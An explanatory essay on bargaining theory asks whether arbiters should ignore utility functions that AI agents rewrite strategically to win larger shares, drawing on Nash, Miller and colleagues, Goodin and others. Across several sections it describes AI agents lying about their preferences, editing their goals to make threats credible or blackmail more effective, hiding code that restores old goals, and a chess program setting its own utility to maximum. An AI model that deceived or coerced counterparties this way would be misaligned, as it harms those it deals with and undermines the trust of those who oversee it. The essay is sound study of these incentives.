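# Discounting bargaining positions that AI agents adopt by rewriting their own utility functions

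## Bargaining, arbiters and the proposal to ignore rewritten utility functions

Bargaining theory, a part of game theory, studies how parties who would all gain from an agreement settle on one of the many available. What each party gets depends heavily on what it wants and what it would refuse, and most of the theory treats those wants as fixed. A software agent may be able to change its wants by editing the code that sets its goals, which could make it a harder bargainer and get it a larger share. One proposed remedy is for whoever decides the outcome to ignore the edit and use the goals the agent had before it. This removes the reward for editing, but the proposal needs a defence because it produces outcomes suited to goals the agent no longer has.

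### The bargaining problem

A utility function describes what an agent wants by giving every outcome a number. The agent acts to maximize the expected value of that number, which is its average over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) use the stock example of a machine whose utility is the number of paperclips in the universe. (An AGI is an artificial general intelligence, and the orthogonality thesis holds that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence.) They also point out that most of economics treats the utility function as fixed and determined outside the model.

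The numbers in a utility function have no natural unit. Doubling them all, or adding ten to each, leaves the agent's choices unchanged. So if one agent assigns 40 to an outcome and another assigns 20, it doesn't follow that the outcome matters twice as much to the first agent. A sensible bargaining rule should therefore not depend on the units chosen.

A bargaining problem consists of a set of possible agreements, each described by the utility it gives each party, and a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they don't agree. A bargaining solution is a rule that uses these to pick one agreement. The arbiter is whoever applies the rule to compute the award.

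Suppose two agents, A and B, can split $100 any way they like, but both get nothing if they fail to agree. Miller and colleagues use the same game. Suppose both agents value money linearly, so each extra dollar is worth as much to them as the last. Utility can then be measured in dollars, and the disagreement point is zero for each agent.

The mathematician John Nash published the best-known bargaining solution in 1950. It is the agreement that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains, where a party's gain is its utility from the agreement minus its utility at the disagreement point. If A gets x dollars, the product is x × (100 − x). An 80/20 split gives 1,600, a 60/40 split gives 2,400 and an even split gives the maximum of 2,500, so the award is $50 each.

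Multiplying the gains, rather than adding them, keeps the choice of units from affecting the result. If someone records B's utility in cents instead of dollars, every product grows a hundredfold, and the even split still has the largest. The largest sum, however, would now come from giving B the whole $100. Nash proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions: it leaves no possible gain unused, it treats parties in identical positions identically, it does not depend on units, and its choice does not change when agreements it would not have picked are removed.

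In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rival rule that gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained, and makes that fraction as large as possible. In the $100 example, each agent could gain at most $100, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also gives each agent $50.

Both awards depend on the utility functions as well as on the cash. Let B's utility be the square root of the dollars it gets, so that $100 is worth 10 to it and $25 is worth 5. B is now risk-averse, so it would take a sure $30 over an even chance of $100. The product of gains becomes x × √(100 − x), which peaks when A gets about $66.67 and B about $33.33. B has lost a third of its share of the same pot because it is risk-averse. An agent in that position has a motive to change what the arbiter believes about its utility function, or to change the function itself.

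### Lying, binding oneself and really changing

An agent can most easily alter the utility function it reports. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, recounts a known result that when two agents divide a good by the Nash solution, each agent's best strategy, whatever the other does, is to report the least risk-averse utility function it can. The risk-averse B above should therefore claim to value money linearly and collect $50.

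Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, showed that under either the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a party who knows the other's preferences can lie to force any outcome that both sides prefer to the disagreement point. The liar claims that every other outcome is worse for it than no deal. In the $100 game with whole-dollar splits, A could report that any share below $99 is far worse for it than nothing. An arbiter who believes this will award A $99 and B $1. A follow-up post, *Lying in negotiations*, extended the result to every bargaining solution that uses only the disagreement point and the two utility functions, since the liar can always claim a utility function that would produce the outcome it prefers. The rules that seem to resist this kind of lying are variants of a lottery that picks one party and lets it decide everything, and these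 leave much of the possible gain from trade unused. The post's more practical remedy is to find out what the other party really values by inspecting its code, history and reactions.

An agent can also commit itself through an outside arrangement, without changing what it wants. Suppose A deposits $1,000 with a third party, who will keep the money if A accepts a share between $1 and $79. Accepting $50 would then leave A with a net loss of $950, so A will refuse it. But A still values money as it did before, and once the talks had gone badly, it would be glad if someone cancelled the arrangement. Because the arrangement is external to A, an arbiter can find it and, with enough authority, declare it void.

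A could instead edit its own code so that it really does prefer nothing to any share below $80. Inspection would reveal no lie, because A's report is true, and there is no contract to cancel. A would also refuse an offer to reverse the edit, because it would judge the offer by its current preferences and a reversed A might settle for $50. Only this kind of move raises the question of discounting. Strategic rewriting means changing one's own utility function because others will respond in a way that the original utility function favours. The original utility function is the one the agent had before strategic rewriting, and the rewritten utility function is the one it really has afterwards.

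It can be hard to tell from outside whether an agent has rewritten its utility function or is lying about it. The post *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* discusses surrogate goals, which are extra goals that an agent adopts to draw threats away from what it originally cares about. It observes that a threatener acts on its beliefs about the other side's utility function, so a convincing pretence might work as well as a real change. Miller and colleagues go further, saying that a successful pretence would be better for the agent, which would get the favourable treatment without acting on the new wants later. They expect other agents to know this and to look for evidence that is hard to fake. If they are right, good inspection has an awkward side effect, because an agent that can't lie successfully but still hopes for more than its $50 has to actually rewrite its utility function.

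### The proposal and where it might apply

A short version of the proposal appears in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, under Udell's *Abadarian Trades* (2022), a post about how traders should respond to unfair offers. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked whether an opponent could exploit such a trader by choosing a convenient utility function. Another commenter, Tom Shlomi, said in the same exchange that one should bargain with an agent that has modified its utility function as though it still had the original one. He applied the same principle to successors, so that if an agent builds a new agent to bargain in its place, the creator's utility function is the one that counts. Without that extension, an agent could easily get round the rule by leaving its own code unchanged and sending a stubborn copy to bargain for it.

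If A's original utility function is u, its rewritten one is v, and B's is w, the arbiter applies whichever bargaining solution it has chosen to u and w and ignores v. The physical outcomes stay the same, with $100 to divide and nothing for either side if talks fail. The arbiter values each outcome for A, including the failure of talks, as A would have valued it before the edit. In the running example, each side gets $50. An arbiter that used v would have to award A at least $80 to avoid leaving it worse off, by v, than with no deal.

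This discounts the rewrite without penalizing A, which gets the award it would have had if it had never changed its code. The argument for the rule is that A decides whether to rewrite itself while it still has u. If it expects a $50 award either way, rewriting doesn't improve the award as judged by u. If an agent comes to want different things through experience, the arbiter still counts its new wants, because the agent didn't rewrite itself strategically.

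How much the rule can accomplish depends on the arbiter's power. A binding arbiter holds the $100 and pays $50 to each side, regardless of A's new distaste for $50. An advisory arbiter can only recommend that split, so A's rewritten utility function still determines what A does. A refuses the $50 and both agents get nothing, even though B did not rewrite its utility function.

An aggregator is a procedure that combines many agents' utility functions into one collective choice. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) considers one example, a single machine that serves several people with different utility functions. According to the paper, the machine needs a policy that nobody could improve for one person without making it worse for another, and the policy must also respect what each person expects to get if the others will not cooperate. These fallbacks, called disagreement points,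 therefore matter even when no one is haggling. The paper adds that people find it notoriously hard to write down their utility functions, so in practice the machine would have to learn them. If it learned them from present behaviour alone, it would learn a rewritten function as readily as an original one. Discounting in this setting resembles preference laundering, an older idea of removing some preferences, such as malicious ones, before aggregating the rest.

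If there is no third party, B has to apply the rule itself. Shlomi's comments describe a procedure in which B works out what a fair deal would give the other side, then accepts a greedier take-it-or-leave-it offer with a probability just low enough that the other side expects less than the fair deal would give it. In his example, a fair deal is worth $10 to each trader, and one of them proposes $15 for itself and $4 for the other. The other should accept with a probability slightly below two thirds, which leaves the greedy trader with slightly less than $10 on average. In the $100 game, if A demands $80, B accepts a little less than 62.5 per cent of the time, so A can expect a little less than $50.

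That procedure works only if B knows which of A's utility functions to use. Under A's original function, $50 is a fair share and a demand for $80 is greedy. Under the rewritten one, $80 is the least that A could accept, so if B relied on that function, it would have no grounds for calling the demand unfair. The procedure also leaves B with about $12.50 on average, less than the $20 it would get by giving in, because more than a third of the time both sides get nothing. It makes sense for B only if it deters agents like A from making the demand.

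### Why software agents make the question practical

People can seldom choose what they want, and can even less often prove to a stranger that they have done so, but a program might be able to do both. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) notes that an agent could in principle modify itself by changing its own source code, and presents a theorem that designers need not include a penalty for self-modification in the utility function to prevent the dangerous kinds. But the paper assumes that an agent's changes to itself cannot affect what it observes of its environment. This is reasonable for a machine working alone but fails in a negotiation, where an agent rewrites its utility function so that others will notice and respond.

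Others can notice the change only if the utility function is at least partly visible. Miller and colleagues make this a condition of any such change and describe two ways to meet it. An agent could show others its code, or a group of agents that want to keep the rest of their programming private could submit to a program that reads each agent's code and reveals only its utility function. Miller and colleagues add that an agent's actions may reveal its utility function in any case.

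The private version suits an agent that has rewritten itself, because a program that reports only the current utility function will correctly certify the rewritten one as genuine and disclose nothing about what came before. To discount the rewrite, an arbiter needs the agent's history, including earlier versions of the code, logs of the edit, and perhaps a record of the reasoning that led to it. Kokotajlo imagined this kind of transparency between a French and a Russian AI that could read logs of each other's thinking through every round of modification. He suggested that bargaining might be all right if AIs could see each other's "original (before strategic modification)" utility functions. Shlomi agreed that existing bargaining theory can serve agents well when they can see each other's histories, provided that they are trying to bargain well.

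All of this concerns idealized agents with a utility function that someone could in principle find and read. Developers train today's AI systems rather than writing out their goals, and nobody can find those goals in the code. For these systems, an arbiter would have to estimate both the original and the rewritten function from behaviour and training records, and could get either wrong.

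## How an agent gains by rewriting what it wants

An agent judges any change to its utility function by the function it has now, so the change nearly always looks bad. For example, a machine that wants paperclips would expect fewer of them if it came to want thumbtacks instead, so it would almost certainly keep its current goal. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of nearly any design will therefore tend to protect their utility functions. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, made a similar argument but limited it to final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. An agent will routinely replace its intermediate goals as it learns more.

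*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* analyzes three types of agent that can rewrite their own utility functions. A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have then. An ignorant agent scores the future by its current utility function, but does not foresee that changing itself will change its later actions. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but foresees how changing itself will affect its actions.

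The paper's example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface that lets it permanently set its own utility to the maximum. The hedonistic program does this and loses its reason to play well. The ignorant program is indifferent between changing itself and not, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic program leaves the bug alone because it wants to win games, and a version of itself that was content with every result would win fewer. The paper proves that realistic agents make only harmless changes to themselves, as long as nobody reacts to those changes. If somebody does react, these agents may rewrite their utility functions strategically.

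### The exception for agents that others can observe

In a talk on his paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro listed three circumstances in which an agent might want to change its utility function. The function might refer to itself, so that the agent wants to have a certain kind of function. Storing the function might take so many resources that the agent deletes parts it never expects to use. Or the agent might be in a conflict and add a desire for revenge, then show the other side the change. Omohundro credited this last case to Carl Shulman and called all three cases odd. But the revenge case may be quite ordinary for an agent that spends its time negotiating.

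Suppose an attack would make agent A lose 30 units of utility and the attacker gain 10. A could retaliate, which would make A lose another 5 and the attacker lose 20. Under its original utility function, A would not retaliate, because doing so would only add to its losses. The attacker can predict this, so it attacks. Now suppose A adds a term to its utility function that makes revenge worth 6. A would now retaliate, leaving the attacker 10 worse off than if it had not attacked. An attacker that knows this does not attack, so A avoids both losses. A does better by its original utility function, even though the new term favours an act that the original function would reject.

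Miller and colleagues answer an objection that seems to show an agent can't gain by rewriting its utility function. Let U be the old utility function and U′ the new one, and suppose the agent would behave in the best way for whichever it has. If the behaviour that is best for U′ scores higher by U than the behaviour that is best for U, then the latter wasn't best for U. The agent could therefore keep U and copy the better behaviour. Miller and colleagues reply that the better behaviour may include the act of changing U. They imagine a villain who can scan utility functions and will destroy everything the agent values unless the agent changes its own. Keeping U and copying the behaviour of a changed agent doesn't help, because the villain responds to what the scanner shows.

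They give three conditions that probably cover most cases in which an agent gains by rewriting its utility function. The agent must expect the change to leave it better off by its old utility function, it must care how other agents will treat it, and its utility function must be at least partly observable. They think the first condition is likely to be both necessary and sufficient, but that it will seldom hold unless the agent depends on others who can see the change. This rules out an agent that rapidly becomes far more powerful than everyone else, because it doesn't depend on how others treat it. It also means that an agent's incentive to change depends as much on the other agents around it as on its goals.

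Some of these changes help everyone involved. Miller and colleagues describe a game in which Alice chooses whether to be nice or mean, and the agent promises to reward her for being nice. Suppose the agent gains 50 in utility if Alice is nice and loses 10 by rewarding her. Once she has been nice, the agent would only lose by rewarding her, so Alice expects no reward and is mean. If the agent visibly gives itself a disutility of more than 10 for breaking its word, it will keep its promise. Alice is then nice and gets her reward, and the agent is 40 better off by its original utility function. Bostrom similarly suggested that an agent might adopt keeping its earlier commitments as a final goal and let others verify this. He thought that agents able to change their goals flexibly and openly could use this ability to enforce deals among themselves.

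These cases are also strategic rewriting, just as the taste for revenge is. An arbiter that discounted all strategic rewriting would have to treat the agent that keeps its word as though it might still break its promises, and this would eliminate a gain that Alice shares.

Reputation can sometimes make an agent keep its promises without any rewriting, since an agent that will meet Alice's friends has a reason to pay her. Miller and colleagues argue that the ability to rewrite makes reputation less reliable. An agent that has cheated Alice can regain the trust of later partners by changing its utility function, so it loses less by cheating, and others should rely less on its concern for its reputation. They add that once everyone knows an agent could make itself honest, others will see its failure to do so as a sign of dishonesty. Agents may then face pressure to rewrite themselves even if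 they would all prefer that none of them did.

Complete honesty can still leave an agent worse off. In another of their examples, an agent defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves if it knows the castle is strong, destroys the castle if it knows it is weak, and only raids the fields if it can't tell. An agent that can't lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever that is true, so its silence reveals a weak castle, and it loses the castle half the time. If losing the castle is a loss of 100 and a raid on the fields is a loss of 20, the honest agent loses 50 on average, while an agent that everybody knows might lie loses 20. Which change to its utility function benefits an agent therefore depends on the game it expects to play.

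Threats give an agent reason to rewrite what it wants, whether it makes them or receives them. According to Miller and colleagues, an agent could become a better blackmailer by publicly making itself want to carry out its threats, and a worse target by publicly giving itself a large disutility from paying. They extend the defence to Pascal's mugging, in which someone threatens a harm so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying. An agent could protect itself by ceasing to care about such tiny chances, or by coming to value revenge on anyone who tries to exploit them.

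### A demand for $80 out of $100

Miller and colleagues also apply the idea to the $100 game, giving one agent an enormous disutility for getting less than 80 per cent. They expect the other agent to concede at least $80. They don't compute what an arbiter would award, though the calculation is short.

Both agents start by valuing money linearly, so the Nash solution gives them $50 each. A then rewrites its utility function to subtract M dollars from the value of accepting any share below $80. A still values a share of $80 or more at face value, and no deal at zero. If M is 100, a $50 share is worth −$50 to A, so A would rather have no deal.

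An arbiter should consider lotteries as well as sure splits, because a lottery can sometimes serve both sides better than any sure split. Compare a sure 80/20 split with a lottery that gives B the whole $100 with some small probability and otherwise keeps the split. Each percentage point of that probability raises B's expected payment by 80 cents, which is 4 per cent of B's $20, and lowers A's expected gain by one hundredth of 80 + M. The product of the two gains falls if A's loss is more than 4 per cent of A's $80, which is $3.20. The sure split therefore gives a higher product than the lottery once 80 + M exceeds 320, or M exceeds 240.

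For smaller values of M, the best award is a lottery between an 80/20 split and giving B everything. The probability that B gets everything is (240 − M) / (8 × (80 + M)), which gives these averages:

| A's disutility M | Chance that B gets everything | A's average payment | B's average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% | $50 | $50 |
| 20 | 27.5% | $58 | $42 |
| 120 | 7.5% | $74 | $26 |
| 240 or more | 0% | $80 | $20 |

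When M is zero, the lottery is no better than an even split. A's award rises smoothly with M, so A gains from even a mild distaste for small shares. If the arbiter refuses to use lotteries, A needs a much smaller M to get $80, because 80/20 is better than any sure split that gives A less than $80 once M exceeds 20.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does not protect B from A's rewriting. When M is very large, the most A could get is still the whole $100, but the most B could get is little more than $20, because A would refuse anything that gave B more. The solution gives each party the same fraction of its maximum, so A gets about $83.33, slightly more than the $80 it rewrote itself to insist on, and B gets about $16.67.

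Whether A gains from the rewrite depends on how it values having no deal. Miller and colleagues describe an agent that suffers if it does not get at least 80 per cent, which, read literally, includes an agent whose talks have failed. Suppose A's disutility covers that case too. Then A suffers it with either a $50 share or no deal, so it prefers the $50 and its threat to walk away is empty. The Nash solution with lotteries now gives A $80 with a probability of 62.5 per cent and nothing otherwise, however large M is, so A still averages $50. Raising M only changes the scale of A's utility gains, which the Nash solution ignores. To profit against an arbiter using this solution, an agent has to attach the disutility to accepting a low share, rather than to failing to get $80.

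Even this version would fool an arbiter that can choose only sure splits. The arbiter measures A's gain relative to a breakdown, which is worth −M to A, so $80 counts as a gain of 80 + M. The product of the two gains for an 80/20 split then exceeds the 2,500 of an even split when M is above 45.

If both agents adopt the version in which a breakdown carries no disutility, at least one suffers the disutility under any agreement, because no split gives both of them $80. Their utilities then add up to at most 100 − M. When M exceeds 100, this total is negative, so at least one agent would do better with no deal. A lottery cannot help because it only averages negative totals. Both agents therefore get nothing, as Miller and colleagues also observe for two agents with the same 80 per cent demand.

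Seen from the two original utility functions, the choice of whether to rewrite is therefore a game in its own right, with M at 240 or more:

| | B keeps its function | B rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its function | $50 each | A $20, B $80 |
| A rewrites | A $80, B $20 | Nothing for either |

Game theorists call this pattern chicken. Rewriting is an agent's best reply only when the other agent doesn't rewrite. If neither can see the other's choice in time to respond, there is an equilibrium in which each rewrites with 60 per cent probability. Both then rewrite 36 per cent of the time, and each expects $32 rather than $50. If A can move first and B can see it, A gets $80. This gives every agent a reason to hurry, and the literature calls the result a commitment race.

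A also takes a risk if it is unsure how B will respond. Suppose B either concedes $80 or sticks to $50. If B sticks to $50, the rewritten A gets nothing, so A gains on average only if B concedes more than 62.5 per cent of the time. Under Shlomi's procedure for answering greedy offers, B concedes slightly less often than that. An agent that expects to meet such opponents has no reason to rewrite itself, provided that they judge its demand by its original utility function.

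### Sums, products and changes of scale

Besides giving itself a taste for large shares, an agent could multiply its utility function by a positive number. Its own choices would stay the same, but a collective choice might change, depending on the rule used to make it.

Suppose an aggregator has 10 units of a good to divide between A and B. A's utility from x units is a × √x, where a starts at 1, and B's utility from the rest is √(10 − x). If the aggregator maximizes the sum of the two utilities, it gives A a fraction a² / (a² + 1) of the good, so A gets 5 units when a is 1 and 9 when a is 3. The aggregator treats A as if it had become more sensitive to the good, although A has only written a larger number into its code. The Nash solution doesn't depend on the scale of either utility function, so under that rule A still gets 5 units.

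A known fix for the sum is to rescale each party's utility to run from zero to one before adding. Pivato (2007) studies this rule in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*. Multiplying by 3 has no effect on this rule either, because the rescaling undoes it. But A can also change the shape of its utility function, which rescaling does not undo.

One such change is to become less risk-averse. A could replace √x with a straight line that gives all 10 units the same value as before. Another is the refusal from the $100 game, with A coming to prefer no deal to any share below 8 units by a wide margin. If both sides get nothing when there is no deal, and B keeps its original function throughout, A's awards are as follows:

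| Change to A's utility function | Sum | Rescaled sum | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Multiplied by 3 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Straightened | 7.5 | 7.5 | 6.67 |
| Refuses less than 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Choosing a rule that ignores the units of utility therefore deals with rescaling, which does no harm by the standard of A's original function because A behaves exactly as it did before. Straightening the function does some harm, since A will later accept gambles it would have turned down under its original function. The refusal does more, because A will give up a sure 7 units if it ever meets someone who won't offer 8. Changing the rule does nothing about the refusal, and an arbiter who wants to stop it needs something like discounting.

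### Distorted reports

Economists worked out much of this for agents that lie. In a distortion game, the parties report utility functions, a bargaining solution produces an award from the reports, and each party judges the award by its true function. The same mathematics applies to strategic rewriting, with "adopt" in place of "report" and "original" in place of "true", at least when the arbiter's award is binding and nothing happens afterwards.

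Gómez recounts a result about hiding risk aversion when bargaining over a single good, which comes from Crawford and Varian (1979), *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*. When both agents claim to value the good linearly, they get equal shares, which favours whichever agent is really more risk-averse.

Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, extended the analysis to several goods. He considered a market in which both agents start with equal incomes and trade at prices that balance supply and demand, subject to certain constraints. For a class of bargaining solutions that includes Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's, he showed that any division this market would produce from the agents' true utilities is also an equilibrium of the distortion game, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing its report alone. Strategic misrepresentation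 can therefore lead to a division that many people would call fair, though the theorem leaves room for other equilibria.

Both results restrict the agents to concave utility functions, which means that they never prefer a gamble to getting its average value for sure. A's utility function isn't concave, because A refuses anything below $80 and so its utility jumps upwards at that point. An arbiter can enforce the restriction on reported utility functions by rejecting any that aren't concave. Enforcing it is harder when agents have really changed what they want, because the jump will then affect whether they accept an award.

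Gómez lifted the restriction and found that the game then has many equilibria instead of one, and that it matters who moves first. This is because the Nash solution always gives a party at least half the utility that it claims to get from taking everything. If A claims that $75 is worth only half as much to it as $100, an arbiter applying the Nash solution has to award it at least $75.

In Gómez's version, excessive claims lead to a coin toss for the whole prize, which limits how much either side can demand. A risk-neutral B values the toss at $50 and will not settle for less. The risk-averse B from the earlier example, whose utility is the square root of its money, values the toss the same as a sure $25, so an A that could commit first could push B down to $25 and keep $75. If B committed first, it could get no more than half, because A would prefer the coin toss to a smaller share. Both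 parties may also make claims so greedy that they rule out agreement, and then neither gains by backing down alone. In the $100 game, by contrast, a breakdown leaves both sides with nothing, so even a risk-neutral B can be better off conceding $80. How much an agent can extract therefore depends on the fallback, and strategically rewriting its utility function gives it the commitment that Gómez's first mover needs.

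### Hired managers and evolved preferences

Someone who can't change what they want can still hire an agent who wants something else. John Vickers in 1985, and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd in 1987, analysed firms whose owners care only about profit but can reward their managers for something other than profit. Economists call this strategic delegation. A small example shows why an owner gains from it. Two firms each decide how much to produce. The margin on each unit, which is its price minus the cost of making it, is $120 minus $1 for every unit the two firms produce in total, so each extra unit from either firm lowers the margin for both.

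If both managers maximize profit, each firm makes 40 units at a margin of $40 and earns $1,600. Now suppose one owner openly offers its manager a bonus of $30 per unit and reduces the fixed salary to compensate. The manager raises output to 60. The rival's best response is to cut its output to 30, and the margin falls to $30. The first firm earns $1,800 and its rival $900. The owner gains by employing someone who doesn't maximize profit, because the rival takes the manager's aims as given and produces less.

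The rival's owner can do the same. If each owner takes the other's bonus into account, both offer $24 per unit, and each firm makes 48 units and earns $1,152. Both owners would have done better if neither had offered a bonus, although customers gain from the lower price. When firms with somewhat different products compete by setting prices rather than quantities, an owner gains from a manager who is less aggressive than a profit maximizer.

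The owners in these models never rewrite their own utility functions. They are in the same position as an AI agent that builds a stubborn successor to bargain for it. A company that tells its AI negotiator to refuse anything below $80 is also closer to an owner with a manager than to an agent that edits itself. The instruction may change how the negotiator bargains, but it doesn't rewrite the negotiator's utility function, and the company can withdraw it.

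In the 1990s, Joseph Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin studied negotiation between machines, including agents that invent tasks. In their example, postmen can save effort by exchanging letters before setting out, and one may improve its share of the work by claiming to have a letter that doesn't exist. The other may ask to see the letter, which exposes the lie. A postman who can write a letter on the spot passes that check. This comes close to strategic rewriting, since the extra task is real by the time anyone looks, and the only problem is that the postman created it to get a better share.

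Such a change can spread without anyone planning it. Economists have modelled populations in which each individual acts on its preferences, while its material success, such as food or money, determines how common its type becomes. Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel showed in 2007 that in almost every game, some distortion of preferences away from material success benefits the individual that has it when others respond to it, so selection won't remove the distortion. In the same year, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed that what is stable depends on whether others can see the preferences. Only outcomes that are efficient for the population are stable if they can, but otherwise stable behaviour has to be an equilibrium of the game in which everyone cares only about material success. The observability condition in Miller and colleagues plays the same role.

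Miller and colleagues consider an extreme case in which many comparable AIs compete so hard that doing slightly worse than the others is fatal. Each could then gain a small edge by giving up a little of its original utility function for one that influences its rivals better, until all of them wanted nearly the same things. This conjecture assumes that utility functions stay visible despite pressure to hide them, but it shows why one successful rewrite might be followed by more.

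### What the change can cost the original goals

A series of changes can defeat an agent's original goal even when each one looks like an improvement at the time. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer that form an alliance, each giving half its weight to the other's goal because it expects to get more of what it originally wanted. They then meet a stronger agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. The extra thumbtacks from cooperating outweigh the loss of every paperclip under their shared utility function, so they agree, and the former paperclip maximizer ends up opposed to paperclips after two voluntary changes.

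The agent could have guarded against this during its first change by adding a huge disutility for any later change that is harmful by its original function's standard. The original function would then limit all later changes. But an ally has reason to distrust an agent whose past goals still constrain it. A thumbtack maximizer wants to know that its partner's new fondness for thumbtacks will last, and Miller and colleagues point out that this fondness won't count for much if the next change could easily remove it.

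A hidden way to undo the change creates the same difficulty. The agent might hide a virus near its code that restores the old utility function after the negotiation. The rewritten agent would not want this, but it might not know whether its earlier self had planted a virus, so it would have to spend resources searching for one. Other agents would also worry about a virus and offer less in return for the change. All of this reduces the gain from rewriting, so an agent with little to gain, such as a few extra dollars from a mild distaste for low offers, may do better by keeping its original utility function.

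## Leaving preferences out of collective decisions

An arbiter that works from A's original utility function refuses to count something that A really wants. Economists and philosophers who defend preference laundering have long argued for such refusals. They were mostly thinking of sadists and racists rather than hard bargainers, so only some of their reasons apply here.

### Harsanyi on malice

Utilitarians judge an outcome by adding up how well it satisfies each person. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000) surveys the problems this causes and borrows an example from the economist Amartya Sen. In a society of two people, the government could either give some of the richer person's wealth to the poorer one, or let the poorer person enjoy torturing the richer one. If each person's utility is the same either way, a theory that looks only at utilities has no reason to prefer the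 redistribution to the torture.

The economist Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, held that a person's informed preferences determine what is good for him. These are the preferences he would have if he knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. A well-informed sadist may still want others to suffer, so Harsanyi couldn't dismiss him as mistaken about his own good. Instead, as Chang recounts, Harsanyi left sadism, envy, resentment and malice out of the social total.

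Harsanyi's reason was that we are obliged to help satisfy other people's preferences only because of a general goodwill towards them. Goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of malice. The sadist still belongs to the moral community and his other preferences still count, but the hostile part of his personality is excluded. Goodin's *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* quotes Harsanyi as adding that this holds even if a very large number of sadists would greatly enjoy the suffering.

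A's rewritten utility function would mostly pass this test. A distaste for shares below $80 involves no ill will towards B, and we can sympathize with an agent that hates small shares as easily as with one that hates the cold. A taste for revenge would fail the test, even if A adopted it only to prevent an attack and never had to act on it. Harsanyi's rule would therefore exclude a preference adopted for defense but keep one adopted to get a larger share.

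### Goodin's five grounds

In *Laundering preferences*, a chapter of the same book, Goodin (1995) asked whether a theory that respects preferences could ignore some of them without contradicting itself. He distinguished output filters, which remove certain options whatever anyone wants, from input filters, which leave the options alone but exclude certain preferences. Most constitutional rights work as output filters, while discounting is an input filter.

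The difference matters in the $100 game. Suppose an arbiter that uses only sure splits adopts an output filter that rules out any split more uneven than 60/40. A then rewrites itself so that accepting less than $80 costs it an extra $20. The Nash solution now awards A $60 instead of $50, because (x − 20) × (100 − x) is largest when A's share, x, is 60. Goodin points out that, in general, an output filter still lets people's preferences shape the choice among the remaining options. The filter would also block a 70/30 split that a party's ordinary preferences might have justified.

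Goodin offers five grounds for an input filter. One is that choices can misrepresent preferences, for example when people don't know the facts or what they will want later. A planner who ignores such a choice may serve the preference behind it. This would justify ignoring a bluff, but A isn't bluffing.

Reciprocal forbearance is more promising. People may agree to give up their meddlesome preferences if others do the same, and Goodin allows the agreement to be hypothetical. Two agents that can both rewrite themselves have a similar reason to agree in advance that the arbiter will ignore rewrites. Each would then get $50, rather than the $32 it could expect if both chose at the same time whether to rewrite.

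But an agent facing a human who can't edit his own preferences would give up a chance at $80 and get no concession in return. Goodin recognizes a similar gap where a majority will never need forbearance from a permanent minority. He thinks only moral principle can explain why such a majority tolerates rules that protect the minority.

Two of the other grounds concern preferences about preferences. Harsanyi describes a heavy smoker who has decided that he should quit but can seldom resist the urge to smoke. Goodin would let a planner ignore the urge, since the smoker himself wishes he didn't have it. The higher preference can also be implicit, as when a driver refuses to wear a seat belt even though all his plans depend on staying healthy. Goodin finds an implicit preference of this kind in the sadist, who enjoys humiliating a man more than kicking a dog only because society recognizes the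 man's dignity, so that his pleasure depends on public respect for what he attacks.

These arguments tend to favour A. The original A chose to acquire the new preference, though only as a means, and the rewritten A wants to keep it, so neither wishes to be rid of it. Goodin also hopes that people will eventually thank a planner who overrides their mistaken preferences, but the rewritten A will never be grateful for $50.

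Goodin's last ground, which he illustrates with Harsanyi's argument from goodwill, is that the reason for counting preferences may rule some of them out. This reasoning can be adapted to strategic rewriting, since an arbiter consults the parties' utility functions to find out what they want from the division. If A wants at least $80 only because the arbiter would respond to that want, an arbiter that counts it is partly responding to an effect of its own procedure. This is probably the best reason for discounting on Goodin's list, because it applies even when only one party can rewrite itself.

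Goodin also observed that people often launder their own preferences when they decide things together. In Thai village meetings, observers found that villagers often voted differently on public works from how they had said they would, because the community's needs came to matter more to them during the discussion. Goodin acknowledged that people also hide some preferences for strategic advantage, but he set this aside as a passing distortion that shifts with the circumstances, whereas an agent that can edit its own code can make such a distortion permanent.

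### Dworkin's external preferences and their critics

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted to exclude much more than malice. As Chang explains, he separated personal preferences, which concern what one gets oneself, from external preferences, which concern what other people get. A white applicant who wants a law school to exclude black students has a personal preference if his reason is that this improves his own chances, and an external one if his reason is that he despises them. Dworkin thought that a defensible utilitarianism would count only personal preferences. Its appeal is that it treats everyone's wants equally, and it fails to do so if a person's chance of getting what he wants depends on how much other people like him. He called counting external preferences a form of double counting.

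H. L. A. Hart and Edwin Baker replied to the charge of double counting by arguing that ignoring people's preferences about how others fare undercounts the people who hold them. Dworkin later said that "double counting" was only meant to summarize his argument. In the fuller version, a utilitarian must regard the Nazi theory of who deserves what as false, and so can't be neutral about a preference built on that theory. Chang finds no contradiction here, because a utilitarian can reject a theory and still count the satisfaction of those who believe it. He worries instead that counting these preferences would make policy depend on how many people hold bad views and how strongly they hold them. This worry is greater when agents rewrite their own utility functions, because an agent can choose how strong its new preference will be.

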